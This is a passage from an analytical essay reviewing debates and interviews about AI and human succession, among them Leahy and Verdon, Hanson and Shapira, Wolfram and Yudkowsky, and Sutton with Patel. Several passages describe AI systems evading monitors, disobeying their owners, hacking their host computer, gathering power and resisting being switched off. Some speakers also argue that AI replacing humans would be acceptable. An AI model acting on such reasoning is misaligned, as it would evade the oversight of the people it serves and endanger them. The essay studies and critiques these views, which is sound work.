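None of these is an endorsement of displacement, and the two people who took notes, one of them very critical of Verdon, don't report one either. Leahy seems to have suspected that Verdon's principles led there anyway. He compared him to a "Fisher-Price Nick Land", after the maker of toys for small children. A commenter explained that Land had accepted that his philosophy meant the death of all humans and called this good, whereas Verdon "wouldn't even look". The complaint is that Verdon hasn't followed his premises to their conclusion, rather than that he welcomes it.

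The debate also didn't show that Verdon rejects the replacement of humans. The founding text accepted non-human successors as long as consciousness survived, and he could hold that view along with everything in the table. Someone who thinks that machines will be conscious, and that people will probably still be around, doesn't have to choose between them until it turns out that they can't have both.

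The viewer on LessWrong thought the two men should have begun with what they had in common, because "Clearly they both want humanity/life/something to proliferate in some capacity". But their whole disagreement was about which of these should proliferate. Leahy wants humanity to. Verdon's founding text promised more humans, but its deepest commitment was to life and consciousness in whatever form. Land or Moravec might accept "something". If Leahy and Verdon had agreed on the viewer's sentence at the start, they would have felt much friendlier, but they would not have learned whether they wanted the same future.

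### Who gets to decide

Verdon challenged Leahy on who would have the power to restrict technology. Someone would have to decide what was too dangerous and enforce that decision, and Verdon did not trust present institutions to do either. Machine Learning Street Talk summarises his side as a defence of growth and adaptability against over-legislation and centralised control.

At 1:11:02 Leahy asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 should be open-sourced, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. Anyone who would keep the blueprints secret has to explain why it is all right to publish an AI that produces them on request. The reasoning is good, but the plane is a weak example, as one of Leahy's supporters admitted. Even with the blueprints, building an F-16 takes special alloys, an engine factory and years of practice.

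The debate then moved to offence and defence, where a commenter later drew a more useful distinction between guns and viruses. Guns don't threaten civilisation, because for every gun a private person buys, a large government has a hundred. A virus that killed most of the people it infected, after a long delay without symptoms, could. Making a string of RNA is cheap, whereas saving one patient takes a hospital bed and a lot of labour, and often fails. So the case for spreading a technology widely depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers at a similar cost. Verdon's argument for openness is strong where they can, and Hotz's proposal to give everybody an AI depends on the same condition.

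Leahy partly agreed with Verdon about institutions. "I just don't trust our institutions," he said, and he thought our civilisation was not able to handle powerful technology. But while Verdon would keep AI out of the hands of bad institutions by letting everyone develop it, Leahy would hold AI back until the institutions were better. He thought people could build systems able to manage such technology without catastrophe, but hadn't yet.

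Leahy's difficulty is that he would have to rely on governments he doesn't trust to enforce the delay. His best defence is that stopping something takes less skill than managing it. An incompetent government can close a factory it could never run, and the largest AI models need data centres that are hard to hide. But governments might have to enforce the delay for decades, despite strong temptations to exempt their own armies. Verdon's fear about who would end up with that exemption is reasonable even if AI isn't safe.

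Verdon's position has a similar gap. He described a world in which some people choose to build things and others choose to live in the woods as Luddites. Leahy answered by comparing libertarians to house cats, which rely completely on a system that they "neither fully understand nor appreciate". The comparison is insulting, but it contains an argument. The person in the woods stays free because laws, courts and police stop others from taking the woods. If machines controlled the world, that freedom would last only as long as they chose to respect it.

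### When is the right time?

More than two and a half hours into the debate, Leahy set out his own case. He argued that if you keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". He didn't claim to know when things would go wrong or with which invention.

He also put it more technically, saying that the world is not ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one player over a long time matches the average over many players at once. This isn't true of games in which players can die. A technology might, for example, triple the size of civilisation nine times out of ten and destroy it the tenth time. Each use multiplies civilisation by 2.7 on average, so a person who cared only about expected growth would keep using it forever. After twenty uses, the average outcome is about 400 million times the starting size, but the chance that anybody is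 left is only 12%. After fifty uses, that chance is about 0.5%.

This is the strongest link between Leahy's questions about growth and his fear of extinction, because it shows how someone aiming at growth can destroy humanity without wishing anyone harm. It also explains why he told Verdon that he cared most about the stewardship of technology in general, not AGI. He said that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons, and recalled that on two occasions during the Cold War, a single person had prevented a launch.

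The conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk of self-destruction is 10% every century, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is about 0.003%. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. Leahy allowed for this when he spoke of removing the bad faces from the dice. An accelerationist can answer that growth itself removes them, for example by settling other planets, so that no single disaster reaches everyone. That would protect against asteroids and most plagues, but not against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to any planet they had reached.

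Verdon agreed that people should work on policy and improve institutions, but thought it was far too early. "So when is the right time?" Leahy asked. "When do we know?" Verdon gave no date, and Leahy ended up shouting that Verdon didn't have a plan.

The viewer thought this was one of the worst arguments in the debate and compared it to demanding a plan for overpopulation on Mars, saying that nobody knows, or needs to know, when to start on that either. One commenter replied that if a comet had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would ignore it until the last week. Another said that if humanity were already loading its entire population onto rockets for Mars, it would be fair to ask about oxygen.

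The analogies mostly restate how close each person thinks the danger is. The viewer did better by naming a specific event that would be a reason to slow down. In this example, an AI trained to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacks the computer it is running on. Someone who says "not yet" can be expected to name such events, because otherwise they could say it about every new system. Verdon could have given Leahy a list of them without conceding that any would happen.

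### "Bait and switch"

Both men often used the phrase "bait and switch", which in an argument means defending a modest claim and then acting as if you had proved a bold one.

Each could understandably have felt cheated. When Leahy asked about the F-16, he said he was only probing Verdon's intuitions and wasn't making a point, but by the viewer's account he immediately went on to ask about an AI that designs F-16s. For Leahy, conditional questions work this way because you settle the principle before you apply it, but this can feel like a trap to the person being questioned. Verdon would say something mild about wanting growth and adaptability, then return to a philosophy in which "good" seemed to mean growth.

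The critic who took timestamped notes found Verdon so changeable that he described three versions of him. The reasonable one accepts that technology has dangers and asks how much caution is justified. He asks excellent questions, many of which lack good answers, and he is the one who admitted to having other terminal values. The bold one mixes modest claims with sweeping ones drawn from physics, and says "all we are asking for is" something a few minutes after asking for much more. The caustic one insults people on Twitter and did not appear in the debate.

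Sorting Verdon's remarks into characters is funny and matches a real pattern, but it can mislead, because readers may treat the character they prefer as the real one when Verdon is responsible for everything he said. His statements under questioning are better evidence of what he will defend, and his tweets of what his followers hear. A more mundane explanation for the switching is that he was speaking for a coalition that included both engineers who wanted lighter regulation and people who wanted to leave biology behind, and a precise answer about terminal values would have lost him some of their support.

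After the debate Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding and invited Yudkowsky to debate him next. The critic thought the accusation was unfair because the first two hours were mostly about Verdon's opinions, not Leahy's. The viewer on LessWrong leaned towards Verdon's view, saying that Leahy had wanted an easy win, had attacked Verdon's character by calling him evil and a hypocrite, and hadn't made his own case for worrying about AI until the third hour. People who already knew that case could see where Leahy's questions about vacuum decay, fighter jets and house cats were leading, but others weren't told why he was asking them. Several of Leahy's sympathisers wished someone else had debated Verdon, and suggested the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. One thought Verdon had won although his arguments were bad.

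### The headshot

The angriest dispute after the debate was about a thought experiment involving a headshot, which Leahy used to argue that competition needs limits. A commenter who agreed with him about nearly everything was embarrassed by it because it could be taken as a veiled threat against Verdon. Verdon called it a mistake at the time but did not seem alarmed. Later, on Twitter, he presented it as a call for violence.

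In context it was close to the opposite. Leahy was describing the social contract, in which people agree not to settle disputes by killing one another and the state keeps a monopoly on force to uphold that agreement. Businesses can then compete on price because they may not shoot their rivals. He could have made the point without mentioning a gun, and the critic who defended him agreed.

Verdon admired competition because it shows what works. But the competition he admired takes place under rules that forbid the quickest ways of winning, and humans enforce those rules on other humans of roughly equal strength. If machines became far stronger than any government, nobody could enforce the rules on them, and they could win by the methods the rules now forbid. Anyone who wants people to survive that competition has to explain what would replace human enforcement.

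### Interviews and a map

Scarfe had also interviewed Leahy and his colleague Dan Clothiaux before the debate, and Leahy and Verdon together after it. He sold subscribers early access to both recordings, then used material from the day in the April 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Connor Leahy*. Leahy spends two minutes of the episode on Verdon's movement and another ten on entropy, life and morality. The episode ends with the joint interview.

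Verdon kept his physics argument after Leahy attacked it. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a later interview that the physicist Steve Hsu recorded for a documentary called *Machine God*, includes 23 minutes on the movement's "physics framework" and a chapter on AI pessimists and the centralisation of power. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent extinction by superintelligence.

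Just before the debate started, Scarfe mentioned the Society Library, a non-profit organisation that later mapped Leahy's and Verdon's arguments. The library collects arguments, claims and evidence from many kinds of media in databases. According to You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024), the aim is to let a person or committee take in a whole controversy and make better decisions. The library had already been working on AI for some time, and Filmer (2023), in *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, passed on its request for papers, articles and even group chats.

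A map puts each claim in one place and hangs the objections and replies beneath it. The exchange about free energy, with the commenters' replies included, might look like this:

- A civilisation should maximise free energy.
  - *Objection:* The decay of the vacuum would release more energy than anything else, so this goal recommends destroying everything.
    - *Reply:* Nobody could use that energy, so it doesn't count.
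      - *Objection:* Then what matters is whoever uses the energy, and the goal doesn't settle whether that should be people.
    - *Reply:* No sensible person pursues a goal without exceptions.
      - *Objection:* This goal comes from a formula, and the formula has no exceptions in it.

An argument map reduces the three-hour debate, with its many interruptions, to a few lines, and a reader can see which line nobody has answered. It leaves out the tone, the shouting and the fifteen minutes Verdon took to say yes. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, defends the method against a critic who had judged it by apps that promise to reconcile two angry people on Twitter. Joyce says that maps aren't for that, and quotes the motto the library took from Benjamin Franklin's debating club, "without fondness for dispute or desire of victory".

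Argument maps also make a bait and switch easier to spot, because the mapper has to write down a specific claim. Verdon's view would have to be entered as either "growth is good" or "growth is the only thing that is good in itself". Hardly anyone would object to the first, and Verdon himself had taken back the second. Neither entry would show whether he cared if humans or AIs produced the growth.

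## Later in 2024: Robin Hanson against Liron Shapira, and Stephen Wolfram against Eliezer Yudkowsky

Leahy never quite asked Verdon whether a future of machines would be as good as a future of people. The economist Robin Hanson had answered that question in August 2023, when he wrote that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants" and that fighting them because they were strange would be a mistake. But when he debated Liron Shapira in July 2024, they spent most of the two hours on whether AI was likely to kill everyone soon. In November, Eliezer Yudkowsky talked to the physicist Stephen Wolfram for more than four hours and tried to get him to agree that everyone dying would be bad, but Wolfram kept asking what "bad" meant.

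### Hanson's wide family

Hanson worked on AI before he became an economist. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

Hanson's case, made in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), depends on a wide definition of genes as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but Hanson says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes have been in culture, which people acquire by copying one another. He argues that developers want AIs that can share our world, so they are passing on human habits such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy. When those AIs help to build better AIs, they will pass on the same habits. He concludes that AIs will carry our genes in this wide sense.

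Hanson compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. He thinks it would be a plain mistake to argue that nobody should ever leave Earth on the grounds that space is so big that space people would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone at home. His reason is that no space people exist yet, and when they do they will be our descendants. He thinks AIs will spread through the range of possible minds as space people would spread through the solar system.

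In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insisted that he meant "descendant" literally, though many readers had taken it as a metaphor. He was using a term from the general theory of selection: your descendants are the similar future things that you cause. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. A novel is its author's descendant, and so are the novelists it influences. Hanson wrote that the descendants most worth indulging inherit more of your features, need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expected advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

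One reader replied that people rarely care about descendants as such. They love particular people, and they care about humanity because other humans have experiences like theirs. Another said that extending a word to cover both children and AIs gives nobody a reason to feel the same about them. I think both readers are right. A father doesn't love his daughter because she meets a condition in the general theory of selection, and he would feel nothing for a pebble that met the same condition.

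Hanson's case is better than the pebbles suggest, though. Adoptive parents raise heirs who are no more closely related to them than strangers are, and some teachers care more about their students than about their cousins. They pass on language, craft and jokes, and an AI trained on nearly everything people have written has learned a great deal of that. But according to the orthogonality thesis, a system could learn everything humans have written about friendship without caring about people.

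Hanson also writes that natural selection "just does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones. This has the same gap as Verdon's argument from physics, since nobody has to want what selection rewards. Even someone who did might disagree with Hanson. He allows that hostility to space people could make sense for those who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. With AI, everyone who has children is in that position, because their grandchildren will compete with AIs for work and energy and will probably lose. Hanson would answer that the AIs are their descendants too. But then they should want the AIs to flourish without taking what the grandchildren need, which is roughly what people who work on AI safety want.

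He grants that once Earth people and space people both exist, it may make sense to promote your own side. By the same reasoning, his argument holds only until human-level AIs arrive, because people will then have rivals to fear.

### Drift, and partiality towards our own kind

Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, he blamed prejudice, because some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and ignorance of what future AIs will be like. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes hearing Hanson develop this idea in a series of recorded conversations, as part of a wider account of how values change and why people fear the future. Lantz called Hanson "our Nietzsche", but was somewhat disappointed that he wasn't more of a poet.

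A devout farmer of 1500 would be horrified by much of what people now enjoy, and most people now are glad that the farmer couldn't prevent it. Our great-grandchildren may well horrify us too. If descendants have always drifted from their ancestors' values, then AIs with strange values would only be doing what human descendants would have done anyway, and it seems inconsistent to dread that change in AIs but accept it in our descendants.

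One answer to Hanson is that AI could change values much faster than human generations do. Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation keeps 98% of its parents' values. About 82% would be left after ten generations, and about 13% after a hundred. If the switch to AI kept only half in a single step, it would cause as much change as 34 generations, or about 850 years. Hanson could reply that values would end up in the same place, only sooner. But slow drift, unlike a single step, gives people time to argue with their children and sometimes win, and gives the children time to look back and decide that their grandparents had a point.

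Another answer accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, that would be a reason to worry about drift as well as AI. Hanson can treat it as a reason to relax only if what our descendants will value is about as worth having as what we value, and facts about the past can't establish that. Our approval of the changes since 1500 is weak evidence too, because those changes shaped our values.

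In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows a weakness in Hanson's charge of prejudice. In his reconstruction, Hanson argues that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Both beliefs are false, the argument goes, so the extra fear must be arbitrary partiality for one's own group. Carlsmith points out that this conclusion depends on the beliefs being false. If AIs really are more likely to kill people, fearing them more is no more a prejudice than fearing tigers more than cows.

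Hanson has an argument against partiality that doesn't need that claim. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, he calls the Earth person's partiality "infertile". A ban on leaving Earth might protect a preference for Earth people, but it would hurt every other preference that a much larger future economy would help to satisfy. Someone who cares about music, a religion and the human species would give up a lot of music and religion to protect the species. People who want to halt AI should count that loss. But a larger economy with no humans in it is no use to someone who most wants there to be humans.

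### Two hours on growth, culture and tigers

In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own P(doom) at about 50% and Hanson's below 1%. He had prepared for days, and his rehearsal, Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024), has an early chapter on "Value-Extinction", so he had thought about how the end of humans relates to the loss of what matters. But the topics he listed for the debate were subjects such as growth, brain size, culture and alignment. He released the debate on 8 July 2024 as Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), and later published *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, an edited transcript of roughly the most substantive 30% with his own commentary.

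Hanson's main measure was the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. Extrapolating from it, he thought human-level AI could be a century away, and said it was "not at all crazy" that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. That was already an unusually long forecast in 2024, and two more years of fast progress have made it harder to defend. Shapira instead tracked what he called optimization power, meaning how well and in how many fields a system can steer the world towards a goal. He thought one mind could have vastly more of it than any human. Hanson did not believe such a quantity exists. He said humans advanced so quickly because they could copy one another's discoveries, and that a brain a quarter of the size might have done as well.

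Hanson reached his figure of under 1% by multiplying the probabilities of seven conditions. For AI to kill everyone, a weak system would have to improve enormously, and people would have to fail to stop it. It would need broad abilities, goals it acts on, and values unlike its creators', and it would have to disobey its owners. Other AIs would have to fail to notice and oppose it. If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, the combined probability is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

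Shapira objected that the steps aren't independent, because a system that has improved a thousandfold and has its own goals has probably evaded its monitors too. If the first step stays at 50% but each of the other six becomes 80% likely once it happens, the total is about 13%, and at 90% each it is 27%. A reader of *What are reasonable AI fears?* noticed the same problem in Hanson's remark that sudden technical leaps and technologies that improve many abilities are each rare. A machine that could improve itself would be both at once. Hanson fairly asked Shapira what the common cause would be, and Shapira's only answer was the large gap in intelligence that Hanson already doubted.

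Shapira then compared people to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Tigers had a few decades to react as the human economy sped up, but they adapt through their genes, over hundreds of thousands of years. Shapira feared that people waiting for the jobs figures to change would also be too slow. Hanson replied that tigers had no councils, crime reports or enforcement agencies, which is a good answer as long as people's institutions can keep up.

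Whether they could is an especially hard question for Hanson, because he expects very fast growth once it starts. In his main scenario, according to Shapira, the economy goes from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every two months, or 64-fold a year. If people owned half of everything when this began, and their half kept doubling every fifteen years while the machines' half doubled every two months, people would own less than 2% after one year. If the use of materials grew as fast as the economy, it would take thirty doublings, or five years, to use up the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids.

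People would avoid that only by owning shares in the part that grows, and the AIs would have to respect their ownership, which Hanson thought they might. He said that when you visit a foreign country, you check whether the law protects you rather than polling the inhabitants about their values. So he wanted people and AIs to share legal, financial and political systems, because groups with ties to one another are less likely to turn violent. Shapira replied that the law had not protected his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that the law can change suddenly, and that someone planning to stay, as humanity would be, should look further ahead than a tourist.

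### Would Hanson accept whatever wins?

The difference in values came up only in passing, and neither man pursued it. When Shapira described machines that are far better at reaching goals, Hanson said that "eventually our descendants will be better at identifying, understanding, and completing goals". A minute later he repeated that our descendants would be vastly better than us in many ways. Shapira replied, "But it's not just our descendants," and went on to talk about how fast progress was. Hanson counted AIs among our descendants, but Shapira seems to have taken him to mean only that progress would be slow. Shapira later listed two cruxes, both factual: whether one mind could far surpass humanity, and whether economic data would give enough warning.

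The highlights don't include Shapira asking whether Hanson would be content with any winner, although Shapira took up the question of worthy successors in a 2026 debate with a blogger called Lumpenspace. His definition of doom already implied that some winners would be unacceptable. It covers an AI that disempowers humanity and isn't pursuing human values, however well the AI does afterwards. So if an AI won and spread across the galaxy, Shapira could consider it a catastrophe while Hanson considered it a thriving descendant.

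The reply is partly fair. Three of Hanson's four standards for a descendant worth indulging have nothing to do with winning. A paperclip machine that killed everyone would spread widely, but it would do terrible harm to our other descendants and would have inherited hardly anything we value, so he can object to it by his own standards. But he doesn't say how much weight each standard carries. If a machine inherits very little from us but spreads to a billion stars, it is hard to tell whether he would mourn or celebrate. One of his readers asked him whether he thinks no outcome is bad, or only that the bad ones are very unlikely. By his standards some outcomes would be bad, but most of what he writes about AI implies that he doesn't expect them.

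Hanson therefore makes three testable forecasts: human-level AI is a long way off, AIs will take on most of human culture, and a sudden slaughter is very unlikely. He also judges that a future belonging to minds very unlike ours is nothing to dread if they grew out of us. Of the five kinds of statement, this is conditional acceptance, but he is so confident that the conditions will be met that it often sounds like endorsement. His P(doom) of under 1% covers only the slaughter, not a peaceful succession, which he thinks is likely in the long run and doesn't count as doom. Evidence about jobs or monitoring could raise that figure, but it wouldn't change his view of the succession.

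### Wolfram asks what "bad" means

Stephen Wolfram created Mathematica, a program widely used for technical computing, and has spent decades studying how simple rules produce complicated behaviour. MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) came out on 11 November and runs for four hours and nineteen minutes. The speakers turned to questions of value early, in a three-minute chapter on "species succession" that starts at about 20 minutes. They then discussed consciousness for ten minutes, followed by the moral value of human minds compared with other computation, and then moral philosophy, digital immortality and copies of brains. At 1 hour 11 minutes they returned to universal truth and personal interpretation for three minutes before moving on to quantum mechanics.

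The fullest account of how this went is *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who expects powerful AI to kill everyone and was frustrated for the first hour. In the listener's paraphrase, Yudkowsky would say that AI will do bad things and Wolfram would answer with something like "well what is 'bad' really". Yudkowsky seemed unable to get Wolfram to say that everyone dying is bad and that they should work out whether it will happen. A commenter recalled Wolfram also asking what "human" would mean in 2070, and Yudkowsky complaining that it was like reporting a forest fire to someone who wanted "fire" defined first. The commenter thought Wolfram was being deliberately obtuse.

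Some of Wolfram's questions were reasonable. He spent a long time objecting that talk of an AI "wanting" something treats a machine like a person. He and Yudkowsky eventually moved on by talking instead about systems that steer towards some outcome. A chess program steers towards checkmate, and its opponent loses whether or not the program wants to win. This wording let them discuss which outcomes an AI might steer towards without settling whether it has desires.

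Wolfram often returned to computational irreducibility, his name for the fact that there is no quicker way to find out what many systems will do than to run them. He thinks it limits what any intelligence, including an AI, can foresee. But if nobody can predict a powerful AI without running it, nobody, including its engineers, can know beforehand that running it is safe. The commenter who remembered the forest fire thought, without being sure, that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility.

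### Whose standpoint counts

Wolfram's questions about "bad" are an example of suspended judgement, and his physics suggests the best argument for it. He told Yudkowsky that space is largely something people construct, and that a creature thinking a million times faster might not see the world in terms of space at all. An AI could have a physics that is completely alien to ours and equally valid. Suppose value also depends on the observer. Humans call human extinction bad, but a bacterium capable of judgement might not, and an AI that had replaced us might think it the best thing that ever happened. The laws of nature don't make the human view the correct one. Then there is no answer to whether extinction is bad beyond what each observer would say.

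Someone can accept all of that and still object to extinction. The listener's own reply was that, from our point of view, we don't want to die, so let's find out whether we will. Suppose two cars drive towards each other, each at 50 km/h relative to the road. Either driver can correctly say that they are sitting still while the other car approaches at 100 km/h, because no state of steady motion is privileged. But every observer agrees about whether the cars crash, and the drivers don't need a privileged frame of reference to have a reason to brake. Similarly, people would still have died even if an AI with an alien physics might describe the end of humanity in terms we couldn't follow.

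Laws work this way too. A government can set a speed limit simply because its citizens don't want to die on the road, without first proving that road deaths are bad from the standpoint of the universe.

This reply changes the question Wolfram has to answer, though it doesn't show that he ought to mind extinction. Even if no standpoint is privileged, he still has one, and he can be asked whether he would like everyone to die. One commenter noted that Wolfram has four children and thought he would go home and worry about them. If Wolfram had answered that he wouldn't like it, the two men would have agreed on the only premise Yudkowsky needed. If he had answered that he didn't mind, he would have been expressing indifference or acceptance, and could no longer have claimed to be withholding judgement. Suspending judgement also gives no guidance to people who have to choose, as those who build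 or fund AI do.

A defender of Hanson might object that this reply would also excuse a racist, who could say that he is only judging from his own standpoint. But others can still criticise a judgement made from one's own standpoint, and the racist's neighbours have standpoints too. Refusing to be killed is also different from refusing to let others live. The objection is stronger against someone who opposes a slow succession in which nobody dies early, because a preference about who should exist later is much closer to what Hanson means by partiality. I don't think this makes the preference wrong, since people have preferences about the far future all the time, but it needs more defence than "I don't want to die".

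The slow case is also where Wolfram's question about 2070 matters. If people gradually replace parts of their brains or copy themselves into computers, there may be no fact about when the last human died, and it becomes unclear who "our" refers to in "from our point of view". But even without a definition of "human", it is clear that a virus that suddenly killed everyone would have killed all humans, and Yudkowsky was mainly talking about events like that. He had ended his debate with Hotz by regretting that nobody would be left to wonder at things, which suggests that the boundary of the species isn't what he cares about most.

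Some people will think this concedes too much to Wolfram. If there are moral truths, killing everyone is wrong whatever anybody's standpoint, and Yudkowsky could have said so. But then he would have had to win an argument about the foundations of ethics before he could start on AI, and he was already having difficulty with the argument over "wanting".

### The fourth hour

In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blogger wrote that Yudkowsky and Wolfram "do manage to find one another by the 4th hour", in the chapters on goals and on risk, and that much of the earlier discussion was tangential. By the end they were discussing where an AI's goals come from. Wolfram had reasoned that small accidental quirks in training could lead to unwanted behaviour later, and by the blogger's account he accepted that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that nobody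 had intended. This was close to what worried Yudkowsky.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether an unintended goal is usually deadly. Wolfram compared possible goals to possible mollusc shells. He said nature has produced many of the shapes that a simple growth rule can make, and each fits in somewhere. He expected AIs with all sorts of odd goals to fit in too.

Yudkowsky thinks almost any goal becomes dangerous when a capable enough system pursues it. His usual example is a machine that has to copy a strawberry exactly, down to the cells. A commenter under the listener's notes explained that the job might take decades of new technology and that a nuclear war would ruin it, so a system aiming to be nearly certain of success would try to stop people from fighting one. The listener suggested that the machine could just disable the weapons. The commenter answered that people would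 rebuild them, and that stopping them permanently would take about as much power as ruling the world. Philosophers of AI use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off.

The shells are also a poor comparison because a mollusc with a strange shell can't cover the sea floor with copies of itself and leave no room for the rest. Suppose that only 1% of unintended goals would lead a system to kill everyone, and that a thousand systems each have an unintended goal. The chance that none of those goals is deadly is about 0.004%. Wolfram's picture would then need something to hold the deadly systems back. In July, Hanson had proposed to Shapira that billions of rival AIs at similar levels, each protecting its owners, could do this, but that only works if no system gets far ahead of the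 others.

In his closing remarks, Wolfram said that he understood Yudkowsky's point better and "could be convinced", but that he couldn't process it all in real time. He said that they had no shared intuition about how likely it was that everyone would die, so Yudkowsky should firm up his back-of-envelope calculations. The listener thought Yudkowsky had been trying to do that for three hours. By the listener's account, Wolfram never said that everyone dying would be bad, though his interest in being convinced that it might happen suggests that he would mind.

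## 2025: Richard Sutton and Peter Thiel are asked about human survival

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he wanted the human race to endure. In September the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had moderated Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky, asked the AI researcher Richard Sutton to explain why machines would succeed people. Both were interviews with sceptical hosts rather than debates, so Patel could grant Sutton's forecast and go straight to whether it was welcome. Leahy and Yudkowsky could hardly do that, because they had come to win an argument about the forecast. But Patel spent nearly 54 minutes on how machines learn and less than 13 on succession, and he let several answers pass that a debater would have returned to.

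### Sutton's four steps

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. He told Patel that large language models are the wrong place to start, because they learn from what people have written and not from trying things and seeing what happens. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore in June that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades. But he is sure that the machines are coming and that they will end up in charge, unlike Tegmark's techno-skeptics.

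His argument, in the transcript that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, has four steps:

1. No government or organisation decides for humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

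Sutton concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" was more or less inevitable. China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported that he had made the same four-step argument in a speech in Shanghai two weeks earlier.

Patel said he agreed with all four steps, so the two men never argued about whether displacement would happen. The steps deserved more scrutiny. Without a world government, it is hard to stop everyone from building superintelligence, but governments have still agreed to give up other things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to restrict because governments may fear that a rival will use it to win a war, which was not a concern with those chemicals. But AI is easier to restrict in another way, because only a few companies and countries can build the largest systems. Sutton's first step shows only that a lasting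 agreement would be difficult, but his conclusion requires it to be impossible.

Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain the most power, fits what people have done to other animals. It fits much less well among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Sutton remarked to Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The step is plausible for machines that are far more intelligent than us and have their own goals, but if machines are only somewhat more intelligent than people and belong to somebody, the owner may well keep the power.

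Sutton had already heard some doubts about inevitability in 2023, at a University of Toronto conference. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that the speakers largely agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns, and that culture and individual decisions can therefore matter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, added that there were "virtually zero instances" on record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Humans have, however, exterminated many species, mostly unintentionally.

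Sutton gave Patel no date, and without a date "inevitable" is a weak claim. If the chance of succession is 1% a year, succession is about 63% likely within a century and more than 99.99% likely within a thousand years. Halving the yearly chance would still leave it over 99% likely within a thousand years, but the average wait would go from one century to two. The extra century would matter a great deal to the people living in it, who could use it to decide what sort of successors they wanted. Bach's P(doom) of 1 "on a long enough timescale" was a weak claim for the same reason.

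### How people should feel about it

After giving his forecast, Sutton said that some successions would be good and others bad, but he encouraged people to feel positive. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, he said, so working out how intelligence operates would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asked listeners to take the universe's point of view rather than a human one. Dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants and animals are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He argued that people would understand the minds they designed and could change them, and that those minds would design others.

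Neither reason is enough to justify succession. People can understand something thoroughly without handing the world over to it. Scientists understand smallpox better than ever, and they keep the last official samples locked in two laboratories. A stage in the history of the universe can also be major without being good, as it will be when the Sun swells and boils the oceans.

Sutton's contrast between replicated and designed minds is also doubtful on his own account of AI. In reinforcement learning, engineers write the learning rule and choose the reward, and the system learns what to do by trial and error. Nobody designs what it ends up knowing or what it will pursue in situations that never came up in training, so the engineers are in much the same position as parents.

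Sutton also said that people could regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate, or as strangers and be horrified, and that this felt to him like a choice. Hanson had argued, as a matter of theory, that AIs are literally our descendants. Sutton's claim is weaker, since it only requires people to decide to see AIs that way. But Patel's first objection was about what AIs would do, which doesn't depend on whether people see them as family.

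Patel said that Nazis were humans, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over events, and that a lot depends on how you feel about change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that a Russian in the 1900s who could see that the tsar was ruling badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

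This is a good reply, and Sutton partly accepted it. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against entitlement, the feeling that "we are here first" and so should always have things our way. He recommended working on things people can control, such as their own lives and families. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one way, because others will want it to go differently, which will lead to conflict.

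Most people already live like this, and it is decent advice. But it applies most of all to anyone building a superintelligence, who would shape everybody's future more than any politician ever has. Wanting one's children to be alive in thirty years is also a local goal, a point Leahy had been making since 2023.

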